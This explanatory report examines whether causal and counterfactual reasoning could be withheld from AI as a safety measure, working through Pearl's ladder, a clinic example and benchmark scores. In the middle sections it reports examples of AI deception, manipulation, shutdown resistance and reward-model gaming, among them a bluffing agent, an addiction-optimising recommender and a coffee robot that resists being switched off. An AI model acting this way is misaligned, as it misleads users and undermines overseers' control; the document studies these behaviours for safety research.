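# Can causal and counterfactual reasoning be withheld from AI while keeping it useful?

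## What is causal and counterfactual reasoning, and why would anyone withhold it from an AI?

Causal reasoning means working out what produces what, and predicting what an action will do. Counterfactual reasoning is the kind of causal reasoning that asks what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. People use both in ordinary decisions. A doctor who picks a drug is predicting its effect, and a court that holds a speeding driver liable has decided that the pedestrian would have been unhurt if the driver had slowed down. Since the 1990s, statisticians and computer scientists have had a mathematical theory for such questions, much of it developed by Judea Pearl and his collaborators.

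The theory matters to AI safety because several behaviours that researchers fear in AI systems, including deceiving or manipulating people and resisting correction, seem to depend on predicting how people will respond to what the system does. One possible safety measure is therefore to build systems that cannot make such predictions, or that do not act on them. But debugging a program or choosing a treatment also requires predicting what one's actions will do, so a system without the dangerous ability might not be useful. Judging whether it would be requires a more precise definition of that ability.

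### Seeing, doing and imagining

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions about the world into three levels, which Pearl elsewhere pictures as rungs of a ladder.

An observational question is about which things tend to occur together in the data. It is written P(Y | X), the probability of Y given that one sees X. In Pearl's example, a shop's sales records alone establish that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.

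An interventional question is about what would happen if someone deliberately changed something, for example by doubling the price of toothpaste. It is written P(Y | do(X)), where "do" means that someone set the value of X. Old records from a time when the price was high may mislead, because a shortage might have both raised the price and changed how people shopped.

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether Kennedy would be alive if Oswald had not shot him. The notation is P(Y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was in fact y′.

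The rungs are ordered so that a model good enough for counterfactual questions can also be used to answer interventional and observational ones, but not the reverse. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) places ordinary machine learning from a fixed dataset on the observational rung, and reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the rewards that follow, on the interventional rung.

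### A clinic with 1,000 patients

The answers can differ greatly, as in an invented clinic where half the patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Treated | of whom recovered | Untreated | of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Severe (500) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
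| All (1,000) | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

Treated patients recover more often than untreated ones among both mild cases, by 10 points, and severe cases, by 20 points. But in the bottom row, which gives the observational answer, they recover less often, 58% against 70%, and someone who had only that row might conclude that the treatment does harm. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A confounder causes it here, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Severity makes doctors more likely to treat and patients less likely to recover, so the treated group includes many patients who were going to do badly anyway.

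What would happen if the clinic treated everyone? If severity is the only confounder, the answer comes from a short sum that Pearl gives for exactly this arrangement of three variables:

P(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σ P(recovery | treatment, severity) × P(severity)

The sum runs over the two grades of severity, and each counts for its share of all patients. Treating everyone gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. Treating no one gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. The treatment therefore raises recovery by 15 points. The misleading 58% comes from the same two recovery rates with different weights, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50%, because severe cases make up 80% of the patients whom doctors chose to treat. (The observed rate among untreated patients also happens to be 70%. That is a coincidence of the numbers.)

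The table alone can't show that this sum is the right one. Pearl points out that for these three variables the assumptions have no testable implications, so the answer depends entirely on them. A second clinic would produce exactly the same table if its doctors treated by tossing a coin, its nurses recorded severity a week later, and the treatment itself turned 80% of patients into severe cases, while only 20% of untreated patients became severe. But there the bottom row would be the causal answer, and the doctors should stop giving the treatment. The clinics differ in whether severity came before or after treatment, which is a fact about how the numbers arose. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that data from one rung are almost never enough to answer questions on a higher one.

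A structural causal model formally describes how numbers arise, using a set of equations that show how each variable depends on its direct causes and on chance. The model for the first clinic has three equations.

- severity ← chance
- treatment ← severity, and the doctor's habits
- recovery ← severity, treatment, and the patient's constitution

In the definition used by Bareinboim and colleagues, a model has four parts: background variables that it does not explain (here the initial chance, the doctor's habits and the patient's constitution), variables that it does explain, a function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. To carry out do(treatment), one replaces the equation for treatment with the value "treated" and leaves the other equations alone. Because the arrows run only from cause to effect, treating a patient this way does not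 make the case more severe, although learning that a doctor treated a patient is good evidence that the case was severe.

### One patient who did not recover

Seventy of the clinic's severe patients went untreated and did not recover. Would one of them have recovered if the doctors had treated them?

Half of all severe patients recover under treatment, but this patient's chance may differ, because failing to recover without treatment is evidence about the patient's constitution. To use that evidence, one has to know how a patient's outcome without treatment relates to the same patient's outcome with it, and nobody ever observes both.

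A group of 100 severe patients can be divided into four types: those who recover either way, those who recover only if treated, those who recover only if untreated (the treatment harms them), and those who never recover. The first and second types make up the 50 who recover with treatment, and the first and third make up the 30 who recover without it. The treatment therefore helps 20 more patients than it harms, but the figures don't determine how many it helps. If it harms nobody, it helps 20. If nobody recovers either way, it harms 30 and helps 50. So of the 70 who fail to recover without treatment, between 20 and 50 (about 29% to 71%) would have recovered with it.

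Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived a general formula for this range and proved that nobody can narrow it without further assumptions. Assuming that the treatment never harms anyone, for example, brings the answer to exactly 29%. More data of the same kind would not help, because a randomised trial on a million severe patients would only give more precise estimates of the same 50% and 30%. Extra measurements help somewhat, as *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) notes. For an untreated, unrecovered patient of unknown severity, Tian and Pearl's formulas give a range of 40% to 100% when applied to the clinic's overall figures. Calculating the range separately for mild and severe cases and then combining the results lowers the upper limit to 87%.

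The gap is easiest to see in two structural causal models that agree on everything measurable. In both, each severe patient has a hidden number, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, that stands for constitution, and a patient recovers with treatment if the number is below 0.5. Without treatment, a patient recovers if the number is below 0.3 in the first model, or above 0.7 in the second. Both models produce recovery rates of 50% with treatment and 30% without, in the clinic's records and in any trial.

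Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, describe three steps in answering a counterfactual question, and the two models differ at the first. Abduction means inferring the hidden state from what happened. The patient failed to recover untreated, so the hidden number is at least 0.3 in one model and at most 0.7 in the other. Intervention means switching the treatment on while holding that number fixed. Prediction means computing the result, which is 0.2 out of 0.7 in one model, or 29%, and 0.5 out of 0.7 in the other, or 71%. If the hidden number were given at the start, abduction would be unnecessary and only an interventional question would remain. Vashishtha and colleagues argue that many published tests of "counterfactual" reasoning in language models have this flaw, because they disclose everything relevant and so never require abduction.

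Some counterfactual questions are easier. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places the question of how people who got one treatment would have fared, as a group, under another on the counterfactual rung. If severity is again the only confounder, we can calculate that 82% of the clinic's 500 untreated patients would have recovered with treatment, compared with the 70% who recovered without it. The question is harder when it depends on what actually happened to a particular patient. Questions of blame usually depend on the individual case in this way. In Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg gives the example of a small child who puts things into the basket on a shopping trip. The child's actions show an intention to help, but whether the child did help depends on how the trip would have gone otherwise.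 One formal definition of harm relies on the same kind of comparison.

### Knowing a cause and working one out

A person can know that smoking causes cancer without being able to say what would have to be true of a dataset for it to show this. That is causal knowledge, which can be stored and repeated. Causal reasoning is the ability to derive an effect in an unfamiliar case from a description of how its parts are connected. Working out the 70% for the clinic takes causal reasoning, because the clinic does not exist and there is nothing to remember about it.

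Language models have read so much that it is hard to tell from outside whether they are reasoning about causes. A model that answers a question about smoking correctly may only be recalling the answer. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) calls this failure the "causal parrot", a phrase taken from earlier work, and tries to rule it out by generating each new test case from a random structural causal model. In one case, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigating. Whether they irrigate depends on the subsidy and on the permeability of the subsoil, which nobody has measured and which also affects erosion directly. The model must say which of the recorded variables an analyst should not adjust for when estimating how much irrigation adds to erosion. Having read that irrigation can cause erosion does not help, because the model has to recognize that permeability is a confounder and work out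 what follows from that.

A developer could withhold particular causal facts or the ability to reason about causes. A system that lacks certain facts but can still reason may derive them from other facts. If it has the facts but can't reason, it can still apply the causal rules it knows. For example, a system that knows flattered people agree more readily could use that on a stranger without deriving anything. Withholding the reasoning would mainly limit the system in cases where it has no ready-made rule to apply.

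### Deception as a causal notion

The case for withholding rests on the claim that dangerous behaviour needs causal prediction, and for deception there is a definition precise enough to check this. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed it in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate it, a speaker deceives a listener about a claim when three things hold:

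1. the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision;
2. the listener believes the claim, and the claim is false;
3. the speaker does not believe the claim.

The speaker can deceive without lying, by making a true but misleading remark or by leaving something out. Here, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false.

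The most important word here is "intentionally", which Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define with a thought experiment in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about that outcome too. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Side effects do not count as intended. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process, he did not intend to destroy the car, because a guarantee that it would be destroyed anyway would give him no reason not to start the fire.

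*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies the definition to a small game. A defender is strong with 90% probability and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It can stand its ground or retreat. An attacker sees the move and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender scores 2 for escaping attack, plus 1 for making the move that suits its type, which for a weak defender is retreat. If the attacker attacks whoever retreats, a weak defender scores 1 by retreating and 2 by bluffing that it is strong. So it stands its ground, and the attacker holds off, knowing that most defenders are strong. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the weak defender would retreat and score 3. By the 2024 definition, it therefore stands its ground in order to prevent the attack, and it meets all three conditions for deception.

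The bluff works because standing firm and retreating affect the attacker differently. Predicting those effects means answering interventional questions about another agent, which requires no counterfactual about a past case. A developer who withheld only counterfactual reasoning would therefore not prevent this kind of deception. A more tailored kind, in which the deceiver infers what someone must believe from their earlier reactions, does use abduction, which is a step in counterfactual reasoning.

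A defender could also learn to bluff without causal reasoning. The attacker sees only the defender's move, so no confounder affects both the move and the response, and the observational and interventional answers are the same. A defender that had merely noticed that standing firm goes with being left alone could therefore bluff just as well, and it could also learn to do so by trial and error. The definition concerns how the agent's behaviour would change if its actions had different effects, and does not specify whether the agent represents those effects. To prevent deception by withholding causal reasoning, a developer would also have to deal with habits that produce the same behaviour.

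Manipulation and resistance to correction have a similar structure, in that a system can use either as a means to its goal. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four dimensions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people when its actions can raise its reward by changing those people. Ward and colleagues give the example of a recommender rewarded for watch time, which can show users either what they like or something addictive. Both policies (rules for turning an agent's observations and given goal into actions) earn the maximum reward, so the reward does not favour the harmless one. In another of their examples, a robot sent to fetch coffee resists anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives. It resists only because staying on is a step towards getting the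 coffee, like acquiring the beans, and it would not need to resist if nobody were going to interfere.

How much of the problem this covers depends on what counts as deception. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines it, without reference to intent, as any behaviour that induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes that serve the system's objectives. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows that such output-based definitions can count random behaviour as deception. A machine might toss one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on insider information, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it would announce that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like deceit, but nothing in the machine selects the concealment for its effect on anyone.

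Shkolnikov's test for whether a model misleads because it is advantageous compares two falsehoods, denying a trade that took place and admitting to one that did not. Only the denial protects the gains, so if a model leans towards falsehood only in that case, this is evidence that the advantage influences its answer. Withholding causal reasoning is aimed at falsehoods of this sort. It would do little about other behaviour that can harm users, such as repeating a common misconception or copying a manipulative style from training text. Carroll and colleagues list such copying among the ways manipulation arises.

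### What "withholding" can mean

Withholding a form of reasoning means deliberately keeping it out of a system, removing it, or stopping the system from using it. In practice, there are four ways to do this.

A developer can use data filtering, which leaves chosen material out of the training data, to try to prevent the model from ever learning the reasoning. Or the developer can train the model normally and remove the ability afterwards through unlearning, which uses a forget set of tasks the model should lose and a retain set of tasks it should keep. Both approaches aim to produce a system that cannot do the reasoning, and both face the problem of recovery, in which the ability returns after further training or when someone puts the missing material into the prompt. For example, a model that was never trained on the calculation used for the clinic might still apply it correctly once a user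 typed it in.

A system can also have the ability without using it to choose its actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest choosing the system's behaviour with a deliberately inaccurate causal model, in which its outputs do not affect certain parts of a user's state. A recommender built this way might have plenty of information about how tastes change, but it would still pick each item as though its picks could not change them. Sahbane and colleagues tried something similar by cutting the link between the defender's move and the attacker's response during training, and the defender became honest. In a second game, where an agent could score only by informing another player, the same change left the agent with nothing to learn, because cutting the link removed useful influence as well as deceptive influence.

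Finally, a developer can block the answers. The system predicts how a lonely pensioner would respond to a certain message, but a filter or a trained refusal keeps the prediction from the person who asked. This protects the pensioner from other people but not from the system, which can still act on the prediction. It is therefore the weakest of the four approaches at preventing deception by the AI itself.

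A developer must also choose whether to withhold only counterfactual reasoning, all causal reasoning, or only reasoning about how people respond. The last is the narrowest target and the most closely tied to the danger, but it is hard to isolate because teaching and medical advice also depend on predicting how people respond.

### What "useful" can mean

A safety gain means little without knowing how much usefulness was lost, because a system that does nothing deceives nobody. Three measurements matter, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

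The simplest measure of usefulness is whether a model without causal reasoning still translates, writes code and answers chemistry questions as well as before. For systems that make decisions, the natural measure is regret, which is how much worse an agent does than the best possible agent on the same task. An adviser to the clinic that could see only the bottom row of the table would recommend treating no one. Recovery would then be 55%, while the best policy achieves 70%, so the regret is 15 percentage points.

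A system that performs well under familiar conditions can fail under unfamiliar ones. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system is trained in and those it is used in. For example, a program trained on the clinic's records might predict recovery using only whether a patient was treated. It correctly predicts that 58% of treated patients at the clinic will recover. At a hospital that treats everyone, it still predicts 58%, but 70% recover. Testing it on more of the clinic's records would not have exposed the fault. Pearl argues that robustness to such changes requires a causal model of the environment, because associations alone do not identify which mechanism has changed. The clinic example suggests a qualification, since a program that also sees severity has four recovery rates that hold in both places, and it needs no notion of cause to get them right. How much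 performance is lost under new conditions will depend partly on what else the system observes.

Small losses in reliability matter more in long tasks because they multiply. If a task takes 100 steps, each step succeeds independently 99% of the time, and one failure ruins the whole task, the system finishes 37% of such tasks. If the rate per step falls to 98%, a drop that a short test might miss, it finishes 13%. Each step also changes the conditions for the next, so an agent that predicts the effects of its own actions badly will end up in situations it did not plan for. But long tasks also give a system the most opportunity to manipulate people. A recommender cannot addict anyone with a single suggestion, as Carroll and colleagues observe, but a sufficiently capable one could try over many suggestions.

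## Does learning only from text and records already keep a model from it?

If a model that learned only by predicting text could answer only observational questions, it could not work out what its actions do to people. Developers would then have part of their safety measure without having to remove that ability. Several recent papers argue from a theorem that language models have this limit.

### One table, three clinics

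Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that the facts on one rung almost never determine the facts on the next. In the exceptions, the higher rung "collapses" for a given structural causal model, meaning that every other model that agrees with it on the lower rung also agrees with it on the higher one.

Observational records alone never determine the effects of actions, because for any causal model, one can build another that produces the same records but predicts different effects. The clinic's table, for example, also fits a third account, in which a hidden factor determines each patient's severity, treatment and outcome in the proportions the table shows, and the treatment has no effect.

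| How the records arose | Recovery if doctors treat everyone | Recovery if doctors treat no one |
|---|---|---|
| Severity affects treatment and recovery | 70% | 55% |
| Treatment makes cases severe | 58% | 70% |
| A hidden factor fixes all three | 64% | 64% |

So the same thousand records are compatible with a treatment that raises recovery by 15 points, one that lowers it by 12, and one that has no effect. Neither more records of the same kind nor more computing power would help determine which is true.

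The word "almost" allows for exceptions in the step from intervention to counterfactuals. If a lamp is on exactly when its switch is on, experiments can establish what would have happened with the switch the other way. But a causal model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The clinic's untreated patient was a more typical case, since two models that predicted the same result for every experiment led to answers of 29% and 71%. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a similar pair whose answers are 0% and 100%.

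### The claim of a ceiling

In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) argues that any system that learns only from observational data is "provably restricted to Level 1 inference". Fokoué counts virtually all current language models among them.

Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, describes a "causal ceiling". On Bai's account, predicting the next word amounts to finding Granger causes. One series Granger-causes another if its past helps to predict the other's future, as a falling barometer helps to predict rain without causing it. Language models can write convincingly about interventions because people have written so much about them, but Bai regards this as mimicry. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, calls the limitation "a documented architectural feature" of current systems but allows that neural networks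 may overcome it. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues similarly that training data cover what happened under actual conditions, so a model has little to learn from when a counterfactual question changes the premise.

The argument combines the theorem, which is sound, with the claim that a model has only observational data if it learns from text it didn't help produce. Fokoué and Bai both add that causal assumptions from elsewhere would lift the restriction, so the argument depends heavily on whether text contains such assumptions.

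### What text contains

Whether data are observational depends on how they were produced. The results of a randomised trial are interventional because the drug was assigned at random, and they are still interventional when someone reads them ten years later. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes this point in reply to Pearl, who had argued that a system which merely fits observed data stays on the first rung of his causal ladder, whatever objective it optimises. Text includes many reports of other people's experiments, from journal articles to accounts of how someone fixed a bug. It also includes instructions, which describe what an action will achieve, and direct statements of cause and effect.

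Text can contain answers to causal questions even when a model only observes the text. Suppose a textbook passage includes the clinic's table, the fact that severity came before treatment, and the conclusion that treating everyone would give 70% recovery. A model that learns to predict this passage learns an observational fact about text, namely which words follow which, but those words answer an interventional question about patients. If the model has only text as it was written, the theorem limits what it can learn about the causes of text, such as what the author would have written if an editor had changed the previous sentence. The theorem does not imply that the model is on the first rung about patients, because the passage identifies which of the three clinics it is dealing with.

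Text would have to supply the causal information that observational data leave out. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures this missing information for simple models with yes-or-no variables. Given all the observational facts, specifying the interventional answers can take a number of extra bits that grows with the square of the number of variables. For a thousand variables, that is on the order of a million bits, which is a small file. For the clinic, one sentence about the order of events supplies most of the missing information. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that researchers also often justify their assumptions by background or expert knowledge, and a good deal of that knowledge is in print. According to *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), a model trained on scientific articles and textbooks has rough expectations about what tends to cause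 what.

Bai's remedy seems to rely on text being able to convey causal assumptions. Bai sees human collaborators as valuable because they can supply causal assumptions that the model cannot extract from raw text. But if a collaborator types "severity came first" into a prompt, the same sentence could have been in the training data.

A better objection is that causal assumptions are not enough either. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that causal inference also needs the right frequencies, and that a model with the wrong ones is not guaranteed to answer correctly on the higher rungs. If a model had the right causal assumptions about the first clinic but put the share of severe patients at only 10%, it would predict 86% recovery from treating everyone, when the true figure is 70%. This is a real source of error but of little use as a safety barrier, because anyone who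 has the frequencies can put them in the prompt.

### Learning to experiment by watching

Models could still be merely repeating the causal statements they have read. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system can learn from passive data the more general skill of finding out causes for itself.

Researchers trained an agent purely by imitation. Each episode involved a new causal system of five variables, A to E. An expert first set each variable in turn to a high or low value and watched what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the interventions that would best achieve it. The agent learned from recordings of these episodes and never acted during training. The recordings covered 1,277 possible causal structures, and D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly.

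At test time, the agent acted in systems where E depended mainly on D. It ran the experiments, found a link that had never occurred in its training data, and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. The researchers compared its choices with the expert's and with those of four simpler rules, two based only on correlations. Its choices matched the expert's most closely. In a larger version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The agent learned to experiment on only those five, even when it had never seen that combination of variables.

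The result is consistent with the theorem, because the agent learned a procedure from the recordings and got the facts about each new system from its own interventions. Agents that could only watch a system did much worse. The variety of the training data mattered too. When the researchers cut the number of training structures to 428, agents coped less well with new ones, and with 195 they did poorly.

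The team also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It played a written game in which one property of an object (colour, shape or texture) determines the reward, and the player finds out which by altering objects and observing the rewards. In the four worked examples in the prompt, the deciding property was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then succeed in games where the third property determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

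These were small systems without feedback loops, and the range of possible experiments was narrow. Every recording showed an expert who experimented well, so the agents had interventional data, though the interventions were someone else's. The study therefore shows that passive learning isn't always limited to observational data, but not that an agent could learn the same thing from records in which nobody intervenes.

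Interventional data alone may not be enough. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) trained language models on artificial worlds with the same kind of reversal as the clinic, where the correlation is negative and the true effect positive. As the interventional share of the training data rose from zero to 100%, the models' accuracy on the direction of the effect went from 0.5 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, with no steady gain. *CausalNTP* (2026) suggests that the content of the data matters more than the quantity. In its analysis, whether a next-word predictor comes to rely on a variable's direct causes depends most on whether the data includes counterfactual examples for every kind of variable. Together with the trouble that Lampinen's agents had after seeing few structures, this suggests that variety matters more than the interventional share, although the experiments differ too much to be sure.

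### Counterfactuals inside a prompt

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) studied the third rung in *Counterfactual reasoning* by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a task with a known right answer. Each prompt lists pairs of numbers (x, y) that follow the rule y = βx + u, where β is fixed within a prompt and u is a random disturbance that differs from pair to pair. The model must then predict what y would have been in one specified pair if x had taken another value.

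Suppose β is 2 and the pair is x = 3, y = 7. Abduction gives u = 7 − 2 × 3 = 1. If x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. The network is given neither β nor u, so it has to estimate β from the other pairs and carry over the disturbance u from the right pair.

With enough pairs in the prompt, a 12-layer GPT-2-style network made nearly optimal predictions on sequences that were not in its training data. Older recurrent networks could also do the task but needed more examples. A transformer without attention, the mechanism that lets the network copy information from earlier in the prompt, did no better than guessing the average. Deeper networks did better than shallower ones with the same total number of attention heads, and more varied training data reduced the error even on data from a different distribution. Preliminary results were similar for simulated populations of predators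 and prey, where the network had to continue a whole alternative history.

This result is only limited evidence against the ceiling. The networks learned a general method, since each prompt came with its own β, but they were trained throughout on the correct counterfactual answers, so this is no evidence that the skill arises from factual data alone. The problem is also easier than the clinic's, because the rule lets one calculate u exactly from x, y and β, whereas a patient's failure to recover only narrows down the hidden number that stands for constitution. Miller and colleagues prove that for any rule that can be reversed in this way, a counterfactual question reduces to a calculation on observed values. The form of the rule is thus the extra assumption that the theorem requires, and the networks learned it from their training examples. The study also leaves out hidden confounders, which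 real data usually have.

### Acting and seeing the result

Most current models do more than read text and records. Developers also train them by reinforcement learning, and a model with tools can run a program or query a database and see the result. A coding agent that changes one line, reruns the tests and reads the new error message has done an experiment. It chose the change based on the information it had, so after controlling for that information, no hidden common cause can explain both the change and the error. The results are interventional data in Pearl's sense, so the argument that a model cannot get past association, the first rung of his causal ladder, does not apply to them.

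Acting also corrects an error that imitation is prone to. A model that learned to prescribe from doctors' notes that omit severity may treat its own prescriptions as evidence of severe illness. It would then repeat the error of the program that predicted 58% recovery at a hospital that treats everyone. Lampinen and colleagues cite theoretical work on this kind of confounding by Ortega and colleagues, whose solution relied on live access to an expert. A model that sees the results of its own prescriptions has another way to learn the correct recovery rate.

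Bai concludes that reinforcement learning combined with search can only imitate the patterns of causal language already in human writing. That is plausible when a model searches through its own text without outside feedback, because it gets no new information about the world, but much less plausible when it gets feedback from a compiler, a laboratory instrument or a person.

Causal knowledge about people matters most for deception. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, usually through a reward model, a second network trained to predict the ratings. Fokoué describes how reward models pick up on length, bullet points and a confident tone, and how the language model then learns to produce more of these without serving the user any better. Fokoué presents this as causal blindness, which is a fair description of the reward model, but the language model has learned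 by trial and error what raises its score. So a standard method for making models helpful also gives them experience of what wins approval, which is close to the ability that a developer might want to withhold.

Interventional data still don't settle counterfactual questions, so acting leaves the upper gap in the theorem open, for models as for human scientists.

### Could a developer count on it?

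Learning only from text and records does keep some systems from causal and counterfactual reasoning. The theorem guarantees that a risk score fitted to the clinic's table cannot tell the three clinics apart if it has no information about how the records arose and no opportunity to act. The guarantee no longer holds once a system can use an explanation that someone gives it, or can try a treatment and see the result. General-purpose language models can use such explanations, and developers increasingly equip them to act and see the results.

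Ordinary training leaves uneven weaknesses in causal reasoning, and their extent has to be tested in each model. Developers have little control over where these weaknesses fall. They are likely to be worst on subjects where the training data contains few explanations or experiments. Human behaviour is well covered, because novels, advice columns and sales manuals all describe how people react to flattery, threats and lies. A model might therefore be good at predicting the effect of a compliment even if it is poor at predicting the effect of an unfamiliar industrial process.

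These weaknesses may not last, either. *CausalNTP* proposes a training objective designed to make next-word predictors reason from direct causes, and *Better Think Thrice* looks for ways to improve models' answers to counterfactual questions. Because researchers are trying to fix these weaknesses, one that a developer relied on in one model could be gone from the next.

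## How well do current models answer causal and counterfactual questions?

The best current models answer most of the causal and counterfactual questions that researchers give them, including newly written ones. But scores vary widely with the wording of the question, and a program that does no causal reasoning can do well on some popular tests. A developer who wants to withhold such reasoning needs reliable scores to tell whether a model has it and whether it is gone after an attempt to remove it.

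Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how to interpret language models' scores on causal questions. That year, Kıcıman and colleagues reported high scores on questions about causal direction, counterfactuals and the causes of events. Zečević and colleagues objected that the models might be "causal parrots", which talk about causes without reasoning about them. Two new tests seemed to support the objection. Early models scored only slightly above chance on CLadder, and poorly on Corr2Cause, where a model must judge from stated correlations whether one thing causes another. Later models do far better on CLadder, so those results are now out of date.

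### A test that a simple program can pass

CLadder includes a program that writes new questions on demand, to rule out memorised answers. The program picks a type of question, a causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects) and a set of probabilities. It then turns these into a short story and calculates the answer, which is always yes or no. The ten types of question cover all three rungs of Pearl's ladder. A question about the clinic, for example, might state that severity affects both treatment and recovery, give the recovery rates, and ask whether treatment makes recovery more likely.

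Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used the program to write 9,866 new questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. GPT-3.5 answered 55.5% of them correctly, which is little better than guessing, and GPT-4 answered 71%. Recent models that reason at length before answering regularly score above 90%, and GPT-5.5 reached 94.7%.

But a high score doesn't require causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on surface features of the questions. These included the length of the text, the first, second and last probabilities in it, and whether it contained words such as "increase" or "not". The random forest answered 87% of the questions correctly, although none of the features describes the causal graph.

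It could do this because CLadder's questions follow regular patterns. Comparing the first two probabilities and checking for the word "increase" or "decrease" is almost always enough to answer a question about the average effect of a treatment, even when the text gives seven probabilities. Another type of question concerns collider bias, a misleading correlation that appears when an analyst looks only at cases that share a common effect. The answer to these depends only on the phrasing, and is always "no" if the question is whether one thing affects another and always "yes" if the question is whether it does not.

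Models may have picked up these patterns in training, since many copies of CLadder's questions are online. To find out how easily this could happen, the researchers trained four open-weight models (models anyone can download) that had probably never seen CLadder. The models scored between 52% and 64% before this training, and all of them scored above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. The smallest improved about as fast as one ten times its size, which would be surprising if they were learning to reason.

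The researchers also removed information that a causal reasoner would need. Deleting the background conditions, the causal graph or both lowered five frontier models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Deleting the probabilities made the answers impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned superficial patterns from CLadder's data. Their own results by question type suggest this is only part of the explanation.

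| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, without reasoning | GPT-5.5, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| What to adjust for | 62.2% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Counterfactuals with a definite outcome | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% |

The random forest did no better than chance on these counterfactuals, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning answered 94% of them correctly, so the forest's shortcuts can't explain that score. The collider results are even harder to reconcile with the theory that these models learned CLadder's patterns from its data. We would expect such models to have learned the collider shortcut, which is the simplest of all, yet GPT-5.5 without reasoning scored 57% on the collider questions, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 70% even with reasoning.

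The results of the deletions have other possible explanations too. The questions were about everyday matters, so a model could fill in some missing arrows from general knowledge, or guess the direction of an effect without any numbers. Both methods avoid the calculation CLadder is supposed to test, but they aren't tricks specific to CLadder.

In another experiment, small changes in wording could reverse GPT-5.2's answers. It answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but was almost always wrong after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On first-rung questions about an overall probability, like this one, GPT-5.2 scored 75% without reasoning and 99% with it, so this sensitivity to wording may mostly affect answers given without reasoning.

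Clarke and colleagues have therefore shown that a high CLadder score is weak evidence of causal reasoning, but not that the models lack it.

### When the same model scores 50% and 84%

Clarke and colleagues also argue that success on CLadder does not carry over to a similar test. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 counterfactual questions with invented names such as "Ziklo", so that general knowledge would not help. A typical question lists a chain of causes (X causes V1, V1 causes V2 and so on up to Y) and then asks whether Y would occur without X. Half the answers are yes and half are no.

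All the leading models that Clarke and colleagues tested on CounterBench scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is about chance. They tested seven OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and four open-weight models, but none from Anthropic or Google. They gave the OpenAI models what they call a "one-word prompt", which presumably asked for only a yes or no.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *The Illusion of What If* that GPT-5.5 scored 83.6% on CounterBench. Five other frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 77% and 86%. In Clarke and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 scored only about 50% and did no better with reasoning than without.

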